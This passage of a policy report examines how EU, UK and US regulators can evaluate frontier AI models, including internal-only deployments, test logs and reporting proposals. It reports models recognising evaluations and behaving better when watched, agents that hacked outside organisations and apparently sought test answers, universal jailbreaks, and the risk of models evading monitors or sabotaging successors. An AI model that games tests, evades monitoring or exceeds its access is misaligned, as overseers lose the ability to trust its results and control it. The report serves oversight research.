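| Sending the model questions and tasks | How the model responds to them | Abilities that the prompts failed to bring out; often, whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter |
| Inspecting the weights | Whether the file matches the tested version; what the model can do after further training removes its refusals | What tests the developer ran, and how its staff use the model |
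| Reading training records | How much computing the training took, when it ended, and whether the test questions were in the training data | How the model behaves at work |
| Reading logs of tests and of everyday use | How often the developer ran a test; what the model did and when alerts appeared | Anything the developer did not log |

In the biology example, the test logs are the best evidence of whether the developer kept its promise, but the weights are better for checking whether its result was right. The implementing regulation names the weights but not training records or logs of past tests. The Commission can get those records and logs through a formal request for information, so it would often need to use both powers.

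A regulator can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download the weights. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that EU agencies are evaluating such models on secure infrastructure. The agencies can test these models as thoroughly as their staff and computers allow, but they learn little about compliance, because the Chinese developers still hold the training records and their own test results.

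### The EU's staff and facilities

A unit of the AI Office called A3 supervises the most capable models. Reports put its size at 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), 37 officials (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico) or about 40 people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing the New York Times). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes "an additional 38 people", but this probably means the whole unit, since the number is so close to the others.

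Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the work will probably need more than 150 people and attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's fixed pay scales. A unit of this size could still do a useful number of evaluations if it set staff aside for them. Two teams of six could complete 12 a year if each evaluation took two months. That would cover at least one model from each leading developer, though not every model they release.

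Expert staff may be harder to recruit than staff in general. tportal reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and that its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. The AI Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

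The Commission can appoint members of this panel as evaluators without a further selection procedure. When it appoints any outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with *any* developer during at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but some of the most experienced evaluators now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements with those companies. The Commission can still appoint them, but it will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

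The test facilities are also unfinished. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments, according to the German trade site etailment, which cites Heise. A separate EU capacity to evaluate models for cybersecurity should be ready in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre also plan a secure platform with simulated environments.

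The regulator could also test models on the developer's premises. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators with access much like an employee's. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include how long such evaluators should stay, who should judge their qualifications, and whether they should see internal-only models, records of incidents and logs of how staff use models. A working scheme is therefore probably still some way off.

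### Access by invitation in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models, although no law requires developers to allow it. In May 2026 it was the only public authority in Europe to have tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had by then met Anthropic four or five times about the model but had not obtained access. Its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so it too depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation.

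With this access, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. These techniques get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But the safeguards were improving. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A published claim that each model "has safeguards" would be true but would not reveal this difference.

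*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examine unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found several weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

Despite this success, a regulator may still need legal powers. Giving the institute access is less risky for developers than giving it to a regulator, because the institute cannot fine them, and they get skilled testing in return. A developer that expected a bad result could decline, and the public might never learn of it.

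ENISA's experience shows how uneven voluntary access can be. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch in September 2026. ENISA also got access to Mythos 5 that month, five months after Anthropic's first announcement and about three months after the company had agreed in principle. The Commission's powers took effect during those months, but it has not said whether political pressure played any part. Even the access to GPT-6 Astra came too late for ENISA to influence the release.

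### Why a good result can mislead

In the biology example, the company continues to train the model until May, so a test in March cannot show what the May version can do. Results can also mislead when an evaluator tests the right version but makes too little effort to bring out its abilities. An evaluator who gives the model poor tools or little time, or leaves its refusals in place, may conclude that it cannot do something a determined attacker could get it to do in a few days. A reassuring result shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions tested.

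The developer also decides when it has tested enough. If a model has a 50 percent chance of passing a noisy safety test each time, a developer that repeats the test until the model passes has a 97 percent chance of getting a pass within five tries, which it could then truthfully report. Martino Lena argues that access alone does not expose such choices, and proposes a public taxonomy that would require developers to disclose what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. Developers would still make these choices, but a regulator that knew the stopping rule would at least know to ask for the results of any failed tests.

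Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 samples from tests and from real use. Given one random sample of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they studied, would rate the correct one as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people scored 92 percent. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 evidently knew they were taking a test, since they seem to have gone there to find the answers.

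Recognition is a problem because it changes how models behave. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed that someone was evaluating them.

A clean record can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably no higher than about 3 in 1,000. But if it recognises 900 of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100. The regulator cannot correct for this precisely, because it doesn't know which runs the model recognised.

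Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected an emissions test, but a model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer can pass on a misleading result. The regulator can reduce this problem by basing its test tasks on real work and comparing the results with logs of ordinary use. It can be less cautious about a bad result, such as a model completing a difficult and dangerous task, because completing the task demonstrates the ability.

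### Models used only inside the company

Logs of ordinary use are especially important for models that the public never sees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may use such a system to write software, analyse customers' data or design the next model.

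Models used only inside the company often have fewer safeguards and more power than the ones on sale. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research that refusals would obstruct. An internal model may also read private code, run programs on the company's servers and start training other models. If it inserts a flaw into its successor's code, the company may later sell the flawed model to the public.

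Charnock and colleagues use a wider definition of internal deployment, which includes publicly sold models that the developer also uses for sensitive internal work. This seems better for a reporting duty, because under the narrower definition a company could release a weak version of a model to the public and then dispute whether the powerful version its engineers use still counts as an internal deployment.

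Kwon and Casper found that EU law, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill all leave it partly unclear when internal use triggers a duty. The EU's AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", and recital 97 adds that a model inside such a system should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper favour a reading of these provisions that would cover most internal models once the company had connected them to its tools and data.

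But the same recital exempts a developer's own model when it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers its research assistant. The Commission could reply that a tool that helps build the next commercial model is essential to that model. No court has decided the point, and either side could win. The Commission may have to take a position soon because it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

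The state laws require a developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". They do not define "extensively", so it is unclear whether 50 engineers using a model for a month would count, or whether it matters what they let the model do.

Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could instead consider a system's function, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Duties could also apply once a developer has used a set amount of computing to run a model. A regulator could verify that threshold more easily than a system's function, but the threshold would cover a harmless model that answers millions of simple questions and miss a dangerous one that runs only briefly.

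### Assessments that age

Companies usually update the models they sell in numbered versions, because customers complain when a model suddenly behaves differently. Staff can change an internal model every day by training it further or giving it new tools. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment.

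The developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment. Under the state laws, its framework sets the criteria. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it reassesses a model when it has reason to think that its earlier case for safety has been "materially undermined". Suppose a company compares each week's version with the previous week's and counts a rise of 5 percentage points on a hacking test as material. If the model improves by 2 points every week, its score will rise by 24 points in 12 weeks without triggering a reassessment. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to compare each new version with the last one it assessed, which would trigger a reassessment in the third week.

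### Jurisdiction before disclosure

A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company, then compels the company to disclose information, judges whether it has complied, and enforces the law if it has not. Kwon and Casper argue that this order fails for models used only inside the company. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as how much computing power training took and what staff use the model for. The developer holds those facts, and the regulator may have no power to demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

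The paper uses the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two senators introduced in 2025, as an example of the problem. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers of advanced models. But the department would first have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years unless an employee reported it.

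The argument is strongest for companies that nobody suspects of training a frontier model. Regulators do not need secret information to know that they should ask OpenAI and Anthropic, which everyone knows train such models. New York also requires large developers to identify themselves in a disclosure statement, and Illinois will too. But the regulator still does not know which internal models a well-known company has, and a request about GPT-5.6 Sol would not produce records of an unannounced research model.

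The regulator could ask for a list of every model in internal use that was trained with more than a certain amount of computing, with the date when staff first used each one. A law could allow this without any technical obstacle. Tax authorities likewise require people to declare their income before anyone knows whether they owe tax. EU law already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the computing threshold. It remains unclear whether that duty covers a model the developer never intends to put on the market.

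Even when the Commission knows that an internal model exists, it may still know little about what the model can do. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code's detailed model reports, which include test results, are due when a developer places a model on the market. For an internal-only model, the Commission mainly receives the general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. If an incident were reported, the Commission would have no information about the model's normal operation to compare it with.

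### What the quarterly summaries leave out

SB 53 comes closest to requiring regular reports on internal models. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose.

These summaries cover only the assessments that a developer chooses to make. A company could assess whether an internal model might help someone build a weapon but not whether the model might evade monitoring. Its summary would be complete under the statute but omit the risk that materialised in July 2026.

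Even a summary that covers the right risk may contain too little information to judge that risk. A developer might write that it tested whether its coding model would evade monitoring, found no cases, and considers the risk low. If it ran the test 20 times, the model could still evade monitoring in up to about 14 percent of runs, compared with about 0.015 percent if it ran the test 20,000 times. The summary could use the same words in both cases, because the statute does not require the underlying data.

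### Proposals for fuller reports

Under LawAI's proposal for quarterly risk reports, the developer would no longer choose which subjects to cover. Two other proposals are more specific about when to report and what to include. Charnock and colleagues describe one by Delaney and colleagues (2026) that builds on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

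| | When the developer reports | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A summary of any assessment it made |
| LawAI | Every three months, and within 24 hours of a substantial rise in risk | Every category of catastrophic risk, including risks from automated AI research |
| Delaney and colleagues | Whenever a change invalidates the last safety case, with short periodic reports otherwise | An updated safety case, with more detail after a larger rise in capability or risk |
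| Charnock and colleagues | Every 90 days or after a significant change in use, whichever is sooner | Answers to set questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance |

Charnock and colleagues ask questions specific enough that an evasive answer would stand out, such as how long models work without human steering and whether anyone has tried to get a model past its own monitors. If a company cannot answer every question, they would prioritise four subjects: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, its safeguards, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

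Set questions also give developers less reason to avoid testing. Under SB 53, a developer that never tested its monitoring can leave the subject out. Under this proposal, it would have to disclose that it had not done so, which would be useful to the regulator and which the company's lawyers would be reluctant to put in writing.

A fixed reporting date is easier to enforce than a duty to report significant changes, because the regulator can see that a report is late without knowing what happened inside the company. But with fixed dates alone, a developer could deploy a much more capable model the day after its report and report nothing about it for three months. All three proposals combine the two requirements in some form, which seems right, although the developer would still be the first to judge whether a change was significant.

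**Secrecy.** Developers object that such reports could reveal research plans to rivals. Charnock and colleagues add that if competitors learned of a large shift in computing towards internal research, they might speed up their own research. Details of monitoring systems are even more sensitive, since an attacker or a misbehaving model could use them to avoid detection. The proposed answer is to publish a short summary and give the details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. This protects trade secrets well. For the design of monitoring systems, it would be safer to let officials read the documents on the developer's premises than to send copies to several agencies.

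Hiding the monitors from every outsider is also risky, because an attacker or one of the company's own models might be the first to find their weaknesses. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about and could then fix.

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate what their reports would cost. They expect the largest expense to come when a developer first lists its internal models, and later reports to cost less because the developer can reuse existing test results. If five employees worked on each report for four weeks, at $10,000 per person per week, four reports a year would cost roughly $800,000. That is 0.16 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. New tests would add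 to the cost, as would frequent reports triggered by small changes, which staff might also be tempted to rush.

A developer's report may be false, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find this hard to detect. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. That seems too optimistic where the maximum penalty is $1 million and discovery is unlikely. A better safeguard is for someone other than the developer to examine the models. In 2026 METR carried out the first assessment of internal risk to cover several companies. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models. All four did so voluntarily, and SB 53 would not have required it.
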